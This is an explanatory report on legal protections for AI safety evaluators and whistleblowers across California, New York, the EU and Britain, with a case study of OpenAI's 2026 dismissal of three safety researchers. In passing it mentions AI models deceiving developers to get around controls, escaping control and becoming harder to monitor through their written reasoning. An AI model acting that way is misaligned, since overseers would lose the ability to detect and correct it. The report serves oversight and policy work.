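A channel may receive no reports because the developer has no serious problems, or because staff settle them in ordinary meetings. Staff may also not know that the channel exists, expect it to achieve nothing, or fear that the content of a report will identify them. Seeing what happens to a colleague can influence them more than any written promise. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns. Even if OpenAI is right that they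 mishandled sensitive information, staff who can't see the evidence may decide that speaking up is too risky.

AIWI cites a finding that people who report internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people try internal channels first, including about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards for reporting violations, so the figure doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going outside. It is still a good reason for an evaluator to speak to an independent lawyer before making a serious complaint, as AIWI recommends.

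The number of reports alone is a poor measure of success. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, Boeing said that reports to its internal Speak Up system in the first two months of the year had risen by more than 500% from a year earlier. This was probably because employees had become more alert, or more confident that someone would listen, rather than because its factories had become six times as dangerous. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The companies weren't chosen at random, but the result is a reason not to treat a low count as good news.

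None of the AI companies in AIWI's comparison published figures on how well their systems work. Companies elsewhere do, including just over half of about 70 in a 2024 Dutch study. For evaluators, these would be the most useful:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of staff who had a serious concern in the past year and reported it, from an anonymous survey run by an outsider | How many concerns the channel misses |
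| Share of threshold results that reached the board before release, in the evaluator's own words | Whether managers filter findings |
| Median and longest time from report to decision | Whether delay works as a veto |
| Number of reports that changed a test, safeguard or launch date | Whether reporting achieves anything |
| Pay, promotion and departures of people who reported, compared with similar colleagues | Whether quiet retaliation follows |

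Surveying evaluators is the best way to tell whether a channel gets few reports because they have few concerns or because they don't report them. If 15 of a developer's 60 evaluators say they had a serious concern last year but only three reported one, 80% of the people the channel was meant for did not use it.

The career comparison is the hardest to interpret. Suppose ten people use the channel and four leave within a year, when 15% of their colleagues would normally leave. Chance alone would produce four or more departures about one time in twenty, so the figure would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove retaliation. In a small company, publishing the figure could also identify people. The developer should give the individual records to an outside auditor, who can combine several years and publish only the totals.

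## Choosing whom to tell: which disclosures the law protects

Suppose the biologist's result has stalled in the safety committee with eight days left before the launch. The biologist could write to a regulator, ask a safety nonprofit to check the result, or call a journalist. Writing to the regulator may be a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids punishing the biologist for making it. In the United States, the law almost never protects someone who tells a nonprofit or a journalist the same thing.

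The law protects a disclosure only if it covers the person making it, the information they report, and the recipient. A self-employed tester who tells California's attorney general about a grave danger may have no protection, because the law covers employees. An employee who sends the same warning to a newspaper has none. Protection also depends on where people work and which law governs their contracts, so colleagues in San Francisco and Dublin who ran the same test may have different rights.

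### California's general law covers violations, not dangers

California's general whistleblower law, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), bars employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation, but doesn't have to be right. The law protects reports to government and law enforcement agencies, to anyone with authority over the employee, and to colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

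The law applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) explains that evaluators need this wording because red-teamers raise concerns as routine work, and an employer could otherwise argue that they were "merely doing their job" and weren't whistleblowers. The law also protects employees whose relatives reported and people whom the employer only suspects of reporting.

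The law's main weakness is that it protects only reports of suspected violations, and developing a dangerous model may not be illegal. It also lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer could argue that unpublished test results are trade secrets. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials is a partial defense against that argument, but it also requires a suspected violation.

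### What SB 53 adds

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects disclosures about some dangers that break no law. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Others have probably passed the threshold since, but staff at a small developer should check whether it qualifies before relying on the law.

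SB 53's whistleblower section, reproduced on FindLaw, protects a "covered employee" who reports that a catastrophic risk has put people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger", or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. A frontier developer may not retaliate against the employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

**Covered employees** are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists four kinds of incident:

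- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone;
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that causes injury or loss;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The biologist, who assesses a biological risk, very probably qualifies, but a product engineer who sees the result in a meeting may not. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the definition as narrow, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only part of the safety team. Until a court decides, people at the edge of the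 definition who make a disclosure risk finding that the law doesn't protect them.

**A catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
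2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

A result can therefore cross the developer's own threshold without meeting the legal definition. If the developer set its threshold at meaningful help for a novice, its lawyers could argue that such help is not "expert-level" and that the same advice is in textbooks. The biologist's best answer to the textbook argument is a test in which people with the model did much better than people with only the internet.

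People who test models' hacking skills are in a worse position. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large it is. Many cyber evaluations measure how much a model helps with such attacks. The Institute also notes that a risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, nor does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents.

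These testers may do better by reporting a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Under the general law, any employee can report a suspected breach to a government agency without being a "covered employee" or estimating casualties. If the framework promises tighter security for any model above the biological threshold and the developer launches one without it, the biologist can report a violation as well as a danger. Before the launch, the developer may not yet have broken its promise, so the danger is the safer basis for a report, though a careful report would describe both.

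SB 53 protects a report of danger only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts whether it includes members of Congress. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' own incident reports but isn't a permitted recipient for employees' reports of danger, although employees can report suspected violations to it. The law doesn't explicitly protect an employee who goes public, even in an emergency. Tech Policy Press describes SB 53 as protecting covered employees who warn the public, but anyone who relied on that description could lose their job without a remedy.

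The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act if the developer has broken no law, and the law doesn't require that office to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. SB 53 may therefore protect the biologist from retaliation for warning an official who can't stop the launch.

### Contractors and outside evaluators in California

Developers often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, but neither California law covers independent contractors. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company over long periods could argue that they are really employees. Agency staff might also argue that the general law covers them, because it also binds "client employers", broadly businesses that use workers supplied by a labour contractor.

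Neither argument applies to staff at METR or Apollo Research, who work for their own organisations and don't fill jobs at the developer. The Institute for Law & AI confirms that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers that make a report or help a government investigation. An outside evaluator in California therefore needs a contract that lets it brief a public authority, as the model publication clause does.

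### New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It won't help an evaluator who suffers retaliation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections and third-party audits, and that the final version dropped both. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and the law firm Davis Polk list the lack of whistleblower protections among the main differences from California's law.

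New York's general whistleblower law never mentions AI, but it protects a self-employed red-teamer there better than SB 53 protects one in California. Since 2022 it has covered independent contractors as well as employees, according to JD Supra. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the Institute for Law & AI says that significant harm to one person can be enough. The law covers reports to supervisors and public bodies, but not to the press. People are also generally expected to try telling the employer before they go to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious or another exception applies.

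### The EU protects more people but requires a breach

The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). That protection began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

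The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* covers employees, the self-employed, former workers, job applicants, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations that the whistleblower owns or works for. It forbids retaliation such as cancelling a contract for goods or services, causing a loss of business, or blacklisting someone across an industry.

This protects evaluation organisations much better than American law does. If one of their testers reports a breach to an authority, the developer cannot lawfully cancel the organisation's agreement in response. The Directive's list of examples of retaliation doesn't mention declining to renew an agreement, but the list isn't exhaustive, and an organisation could argue that non-renewal is a loss of business.

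The Directive protects people only if EU law governs their professional relationship, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. They say this includes people based in the EU, even on a foreign contract, and people elsewhere with an EU employment contract. An employee in San Francisco on a Californian contract doesn't qualify, even if the developer sells the model in Europe.

The report must also concern a breach of EU law. This includes breaches that are very likely to occur and conduct that obeys a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. A danger alone isn't enough, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Launching a model with a known and unaddressed weapons capability could therefore be a breach, even if the same finding would reveal no violation in California.

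Protection is less certain when the model is unreleased, because the text of the AI Act archived by ETO excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. With the launch eight days away, the biologist could still reasonably say that a breach was very likely to occur. Someone worried about a model used only inside the developer has a weaker case, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection applies.

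People can choose freely between their employer's reporting channel and a public authority. They can also go public, but only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- They reported to an authority, directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six for an authority in justified cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
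- They have reasonable grounds to fear that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy evidence.

Three months is too long for the biologist, who would have to argue that the danger is imminent. That argument is strong if the developer is about to release the model's weights, because it cannot take them back. It is weaker if customers can use the model only through a service that the developer can switch off.

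Someone who meets the conditions isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets, as long as they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive these rights. The necessity requirement would still rule out publishing the hazardous laboratory step.

Evaluators should check national law before relying on any of this. Koivula and Koch report that member states differ in how they have implemented the right to go public, often treating it as a last resort. In 2024 the European Commission found that several countries needed to improve their laws, including the protections against retaliation.

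### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, runs its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is open to anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides such a model. They can report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names.

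According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. The biologist's model could go on sale before that decision. Feedback on any action can take three months, or six in exceptional cases.

People outside the Directive's scope don't gain its protection by using the tool. A Californian employee can use the tool but would have only anonymity for protection, because an EU office is almost certainly not a "federal authority" under SB 53, and California's general law covers only violations of American rules.

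### British law asks whether the disclosure was reasonable

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken. They must reasonably believe that the information tends to show the danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Telling an employer or a lawyer is the easiest route. Workers can also go to a member of Parliament, or to a regulator on an official list if it covers the matter. Before going to a regulator, they would need to check which one on the list, if any, deals with AI.

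Disclosures to anyone else, including nonprofits and journalists, must meet stricter conditions. The worker must believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and act reasonably. Unless the problem is exceptionally serious, they must also have already reported the matter or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

A tribunal considers who received the information when it decides whether the worker acted reasonably. A confidential report to a competent safety organisation should therefore be easier to defend than an interview with a newspaper. American law doesn't make this sensible distinction.

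British whistleblowing law covers agency staff and some contractors but doesn't protect an evaluation organisation's agreement with a developer. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, reports that the Court of Appeal refused to extend protection to job applicants outside the National Health Service. According to a critical submission to the UK Parliament, employment tribunals can't investigate the danger a worker reported. An evaluator could therefore win a case without anyone examining the model.

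### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report one of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
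- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem. The bill is much broader than SB 53 because it sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't limit protection to safety staff. But it covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. The biologist would have a stronger claim to protection after the safety committee had ignored the result than on the day of the finding.

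The bill would probably fail to cover many outside evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work. Since METR takes no payment for its assessments, a developer could argue that it doesn't employ METR's staff, so the bill doesn't bar it from retaliating against them. The financial independence that makes METR's findings more credible would leave its staff with less protection than a red-teamer on the developer's payroll has. Congress could fix this by also covering anyone who evaluates a model under an agreement with its developer, paid or not.

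The bill has support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the Senate's health and labour committee to back it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action since the bill's referral to that committee in May 2025. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged the Senate to require government safety standards and independent evaluations. It said that whistleblower protections deserved attention but left them out of its minimum demands, so Congress could meet those demands without protecting evaluators.

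### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three larger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections should survive.

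Whatever whistleblower terms Congress attaches to these bills, they would let evaluators report to an official who could stop a launch, and they would make some dangers violations of the law. The MONITOR Act, for example, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An employee in California who learned that their company was about to release one without approval could then report a violation of federal law, and the state's general whistleblower law already protects such reports.

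Anthropic has proposed making some disclosures compulsory. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, such as a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

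A duty to report protects evaluators in a way that a right to report doesn't, because the developer can't blame them for choosing to speak. Developers also know in advance that any registered evaluator would have to make the same report. But the draft counts the reporting deadline from the end of the assessment, so a developer could delay the report by asking for another test. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. Unless it also restricted non-renewal, an evaluator that reported as required could still lose its next contract.

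### Telling a safety organisation

The American laws and bills that protect evaluators mostly cover only disclosures to officials and the employer. This limit became a public controversy in October 2026, because the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law protecting that kind of disclosure and said it "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock added that this didn't settle whether the dismissals were right.

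Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, criticised how far the gag clauses in OpenAI's old exit agreements went. Bullock's quoted statement gives no reasons for drawing the line at private organisations, but there are good ones. Officials work under secrecy laws and answer to an elected government, while a nonprofit answers to its board and donors. Anyone can set up a "safety organisation", including a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Even honest organisations get attacked, as METR was when someone stole one of its access keys. If the law protected disclosures to every private safety organisation, developers would have little control over where their most valuable secrets went.

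These objections are much weaker if the law names the organisations. Accredited evaluators could meet a security standard, disclose their ties to competitors, and accept a legal duty of confidentiality. Many already handle similar secrets with developers' permission. Nolan observes that OpenAI is distinguishing sanctioned from unsanctioned sharing just as the industry begins to give outside groups access. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Staff at most developers may therefore soon have a vetted outsider to talk to, but no legal right to talk to them without the developer's permission.

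The best argument for such a right is expertise. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services need access to specialists to evaluate reports about catastrophic AI risks. An official with no such specialist on staff may take weeks to understand the biologist's result. An evaluator that runs the same kind of test could quickly see whether the result was sound and, if it was wrong, tell the biologist, which would spare the developer an investigation.

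A law along these lines would need several limits:

- A public authority, not the developer, would accredit the recipients.
- Staff could disclose only what the recipient needed to assess the concern, and never model weights or working credentials.
- The recipient would have to pass a serious and credible concern to a regulator within, say, three working days.
- The developer could not reduce a recipient's access because it had accepted a report.

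Without the last rule, evaluators might refuse to listen. An evaluator that relies on good relations with developers, as METR says it does, has a reason to turn away an employee who brings confidential documents from a company it hopes to assess next. Accreditation could also become a way to exclude critics, so the authority should publish its criteria and allow appeals. With these safeguards, the case for protecting disclosures to accredited evaluators is stronger than the case against. Bullock's doubt remains persuasive for unvetted organisations.

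European law has a similar gap. The Directive protects internal reports, reports to an authority and public disclosures, and a private conversation with a nonprofit seems to be none of these. The Directive also protects "facilitators" who help someone report, but only individuals, so support organisations don't qualify. In an emergency, the biologist might be better protected for publishing a result than for asking an expert to check it in confidence.

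Some services try to work within these limits. Koivula and Koch, who founded AIWI, describe its "Third Opinion" service, which lets insiders ask experts anonymous questions without revealing confidential information. The biologist could ask what kinds of help experts would consider "expert-level" without mentioning a model or a result. Another service, Psst, stores encrypted concerns and can wait to contact the person until someone else reports something similar. Neither service can confirm the biologist's result, because that would require the confidential data.

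### Telling a journalist

Protecting disclosures to the press is harder to justify. Nobody can take back a published secret, and a reporter may not recognise which biological detail is hazardous. But Sayidali and colleagues note that journalists succeeded where the law didn't when OpenAI threatened former employees' equity.

AIWI wants Congress to amend the AI Whistleblower Protection Act so that it covers public disclosure if other routes have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the EU's rule and would leave the press as a last resort. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by protecting the publication of conclusions but not of hazardous details or security information.

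Until the law changes, an evaluator in California should report to a protected recipient first and keep proof of the date. If the evaluator then sends the same documents to a journalist, the developer can cite that second disclosure as a lawful reason for dismissal, even though the first was protected.

### One finding, three people and four recipients

The table covers a hypothetical case in which an unreleased model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the developer has so far broken no law but hasn't responded appropriately to the danger. The employee is the biologist. The contractor is a self-employed red-teamer whom the developer pays. The outside evaluator works for a nonprofit that has an agreement with the developer but takes no fee. Each entry concerns retaliation by the developer.

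"If breach" means the person must reasonably believe the launch would break the AI Act. In the EU, the safest way to tell a manager is through the official internal channel. The regulator is the attorney general in California, a competent authority in the EU, and a listed body whose remit covers the matter in Britain.

| Who tells whom | California | EU | Britain | Federal whistleblower bill, if passed |
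|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee tells a manager | Yes | If breach | Yes | Yes |
| Employee tells a regulator | Yes | If breach | Yes | Yes |
| Employee tells a safety nonprofit | No | Probably not | If reasonable and the stricter conditions are met | No |
| Employee tells a journalist | No | If breach, and a condition for going public is met | If reasonable and the stricter conditions are met | No |
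| Contractor tells a manager | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | If breach | Depends on whether they count as a worker | Yes |
| Contractor tells a regulator | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | If breach | Depends on whether they count as a worker | Yes |
| Contractor tells a safety nonprofit | No | Probably not | As for an employee, if they count as a worker | No |
| Contractor tells a journalist | No | If breach, and a condition for going public is met | As for an employee, if they count as a worker | No |
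| Outside evaluator tells a manager at the developer | No | Uncertain, even if breach | Probably not | Probably not |
| Outside evaluator tells a regulator | No | If breach | Probably not | Probably not |
| Outside evaluator tells a safety nonprofit | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Outside evaluator tells a journalist | No | If breach, and a condition for going public is met | Probably not | No |

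## How to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline

A developer can still dismiss someone who has made a protected disclosure, as long as it does so for another reason. Suppose the biologist copies the test record to a home laptop against company rules, then warns California's attorney general about the dangerous model. Three weeks later, the developer dismisses the biologist, citing the copying. The disclosure and the breach both happened, so the dispute is about whether the copying was the real reason or a pretext. The managers may also have acted for both reasons, and courts handle such cases with rules about who has to prove what.

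An investigator can't observe a motive and has to infer it from facts such as these:

1. What did the person report, and to whom?
2. Did whoever chose the punishment know about the report?
3. How soon after the report did the punishment come?
4. Was the rule clear before the person broke it?
5. How did the employer treat other people who broke the same rule?
6. Have the employer's stated reasons changed?
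7. Could the accused see the allegations and answer them before the decision?

### How each sign can mislead

A specific finding that threatened a launch gives managers a motive to retaliate. But safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any safety researcher a developer dismisses will have criticised something. An employee who expects to be dismissed can also file a report first so that the dismissal looks like retaliation.

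Managers can't retaliate over a report they've never heard of, but an executive who resents it can start an investigation and pass the file to a colleague who can honestly deny knowing about the report. In a small company, everyone may know about the report, so a manager's knowledge of it proves little by itself.

People usually notice timing first, but for evaluators it is often weak evidence of retaliation. If someone raises concerns at random about once a month, there is a 63% chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before an unrelated dismissal. For someone who raises one concern a year, the chance is only 8%. A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation either, because a manager can wait for the next round of layoffs.

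An unclear rule lets managers choose whom to punish. Employees often say that everyone did the same thing, and they may be right, but they mostly know their own team's habits. Some conduct, such as giving a competitor the model's weights, is also obviously wrong without a written rule.

**The treatment of other rule-breakers** is usually the best evidence. Suppose 20 people broke a rule, five of them had criticised the company's safety, and the company dismissed three people, all of them critics. Three people picked at random from the 20 would all be critics less than 1% of the time. The critics' breaches may have been more serious, though, so the investigator has to compare what each person did. How the company found the breaches also matters, because a company that searches only its critics' phones will find only their breaches, and can then truthfully report that it punished every breach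 it found.

An employer loses credibility if it first blames a reorganisation and later blames poor performance. Adding detail to the original reason is less suspicious, because lawyers often advise employers to say little at first. Even a consistent reason may be unreliable, since it may be vague enough to fit any evidence that emerges later.

Employers who care whether an allegation is true normally ask the accused about it. But a company that suspects a leak may have to cut off access at once, before anyone can take more files or delete evidence. Most American employers can also dismiss people without a hearing, so an abrupt dismissal may be harsh but not retaliatory.

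Records from before the dispute are better evidence than later explanations because nobody wrote them to support a side in it. In the biologist's case, the most useful record would be a list of everyone who had copied test files home in the past two years, showing whether and how each person was disciplined.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The best-known recent dispute of this kind concerns Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI.

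| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face attack |
| 1 September | *The Information* publishes an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promises to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI |
| 1 October | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the three dismissals |
| 7 October | An OpenAI research leader circulates an internal memo about them |
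| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies |
| 9 October | OpenAI replies publicly |
| By 23 October | Press reports describe the role of private messages on the app Signal |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Altman |

In their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work and gave their explanations. They added details in posts on X. NPR and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quoted those posts.

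Korbak studied whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning (chain-of-thought monitorability), including why this ability had declined in Astra-class models. He was also METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while he was doing it.

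Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. He said he learned in his exit call that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

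Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and then co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined "pacing", a term that staff at several companies used when calling for slower AI development. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared unlabeled in her own inbox. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

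The three also denied being the source for the 1 September article. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to limit the development of models that people can't monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted by Forlini, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, CBS News reported. It also told Chan that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

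The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The research leader wrote in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep embedding outside evaluators, preserve monitorability, and let staff work with outside safety groups under clear rules.

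More details came out later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that they had leaked model designs. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

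OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. An incident like that might well lead a company to react severely to private chats about its work. It might also lead the company to suspect employees who talk to outsiders but had no part in the bugging.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because security-conscious people use them routinely, as do people with something to hide. Using them may break a rule about keeping work records, which would be a real offence but a different one from leaking. The researchers also lose messages that could have cleared them.

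### What the signs suggest

**What they reported.** All three had supported positions that could slow OpenAI down or expose it to more scrutiny. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, 2026, republished from the *Wall Street Journal*) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside examination. But none has publicly identified a specific finding or warning that led to the dismissals. Without one, it is harder to test Balesni's broader allegation that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

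OpenAI's leaders almost certainly knew about some of this work, since they had assigned Korbak to deal with METR and, according to the letter, Balesni was coordinating with board members. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision or what prompted the investigation.

The timing is consistent with either retaliation or ordinary discipline. The dismissals came about five weeks after METR's report and a month after the article about Astra, which could have prompted a genuine hunt for a leak. OpenAI's plan to bring in more evaluators is also inconclusive. A company that wanted to silence people who talked to METR would be unlikely to invite METR back, unless it wanted to control those conversations more tightly.

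The main dispute is over **how clear the rule was**. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say they followed the norms of the time. Their letter asks OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI agreed with that recommendation, which suggests the existing rules could have been clearer. Unclear rules would help Korbak and Balesni more than Wang, whose case is about an inbox.

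Nothing is publicly known about how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same things. It would help to know how many other staff used disappearing messages with outside researchers, and whether OpenAI checked their phones too.

OpenAI's public reason has been fairly consistent. Nolan quotes an early statement about "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which fits the dispute over Wang's email, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have invented this reason after the criticism began. OpenAI has been less clear about whether communication with METR was also a reason. Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to it, while Korbak says it was the only reason he heard. OpenAI's statement to NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator implies that this work was part of the mishandling.

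If the researchers' account is accurate, they seem to have had little chance to answer the allegations. Korbak received no details, and nobody asked the three about the alleged memo. The phone checks suggest that they knew about an investigation before it ended, but not that they knew what the allegations were.

The public record doesn't establish retaliation or misconduct, but there is good reason to criticise the process. OpenAI could have given the three people concerned the allegations in writing without telling anyone else.

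### Which documents would settle the dispute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three, that Korbak was METR's contact, or that the company cited the handling of sensitive information as its reason. Wang acknowledges opening a sensitive email. Records that should exist could settle most of the disputed points.

| Disputed or undisclosed point | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the three share confidential information? | The files and surviving messages, including the copies held by METR and Redwood Research |
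| Was Korbak's contact with METR within the rules? | Dated versions of the policy, OpenAI's agreement with METR and Korbak's instructions |
| Did senior staff approve Balesni's outside work? | His messages to managers, executives and board members |
| Was Wang's access an accident? | The email system's access log, her requests to IT and her message to the executive |
| Did anyone share a board-level memo? | The memo's access and forwarding records |
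| Why did OpenAI start the investigation? | The first request to investigate, with its date and author |
| Why did it dismiss them? | The investigator's report, the decision-makers' messages and notes of the exit calls |
| Did it treat others the same way? | An anonymised list of similar breaches and punishments |

Wang's case should be the easiest to resolve, because computer logs would show whether she opened one message or searched for many. Korbak's is harder because an email to METR might contain an internal detail that OpenAI considers confidential but that METR needed to understand the attack. The investigator would then have to decide both whether Korbak shared the detail and whether he had permission to.

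OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies that received the letter, could hire an outside investigator to read all of this in confidence. The investigator could publish a one-page finding on each person without revealing a model design. If the three agreed in writing to the release of their personnel records, OpenAI couldn't cite their privacy as a reason for silence.

### What officials have asked

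Representative Greg Casar of Texas led the House Democrats' letter of 29 October. According to Constantin, it contains 11 sets of questions, including ones about what the three shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

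The letter also recounts a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This would be strong evidence of a motive if either employee was among the three, but Constantin's account of the letter doesn't identify them.

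Casar and colleagues asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The company can answer no, as it already has for these three. A better question would be how it had punished people who mishandled similar information but had not raised safety concerns.

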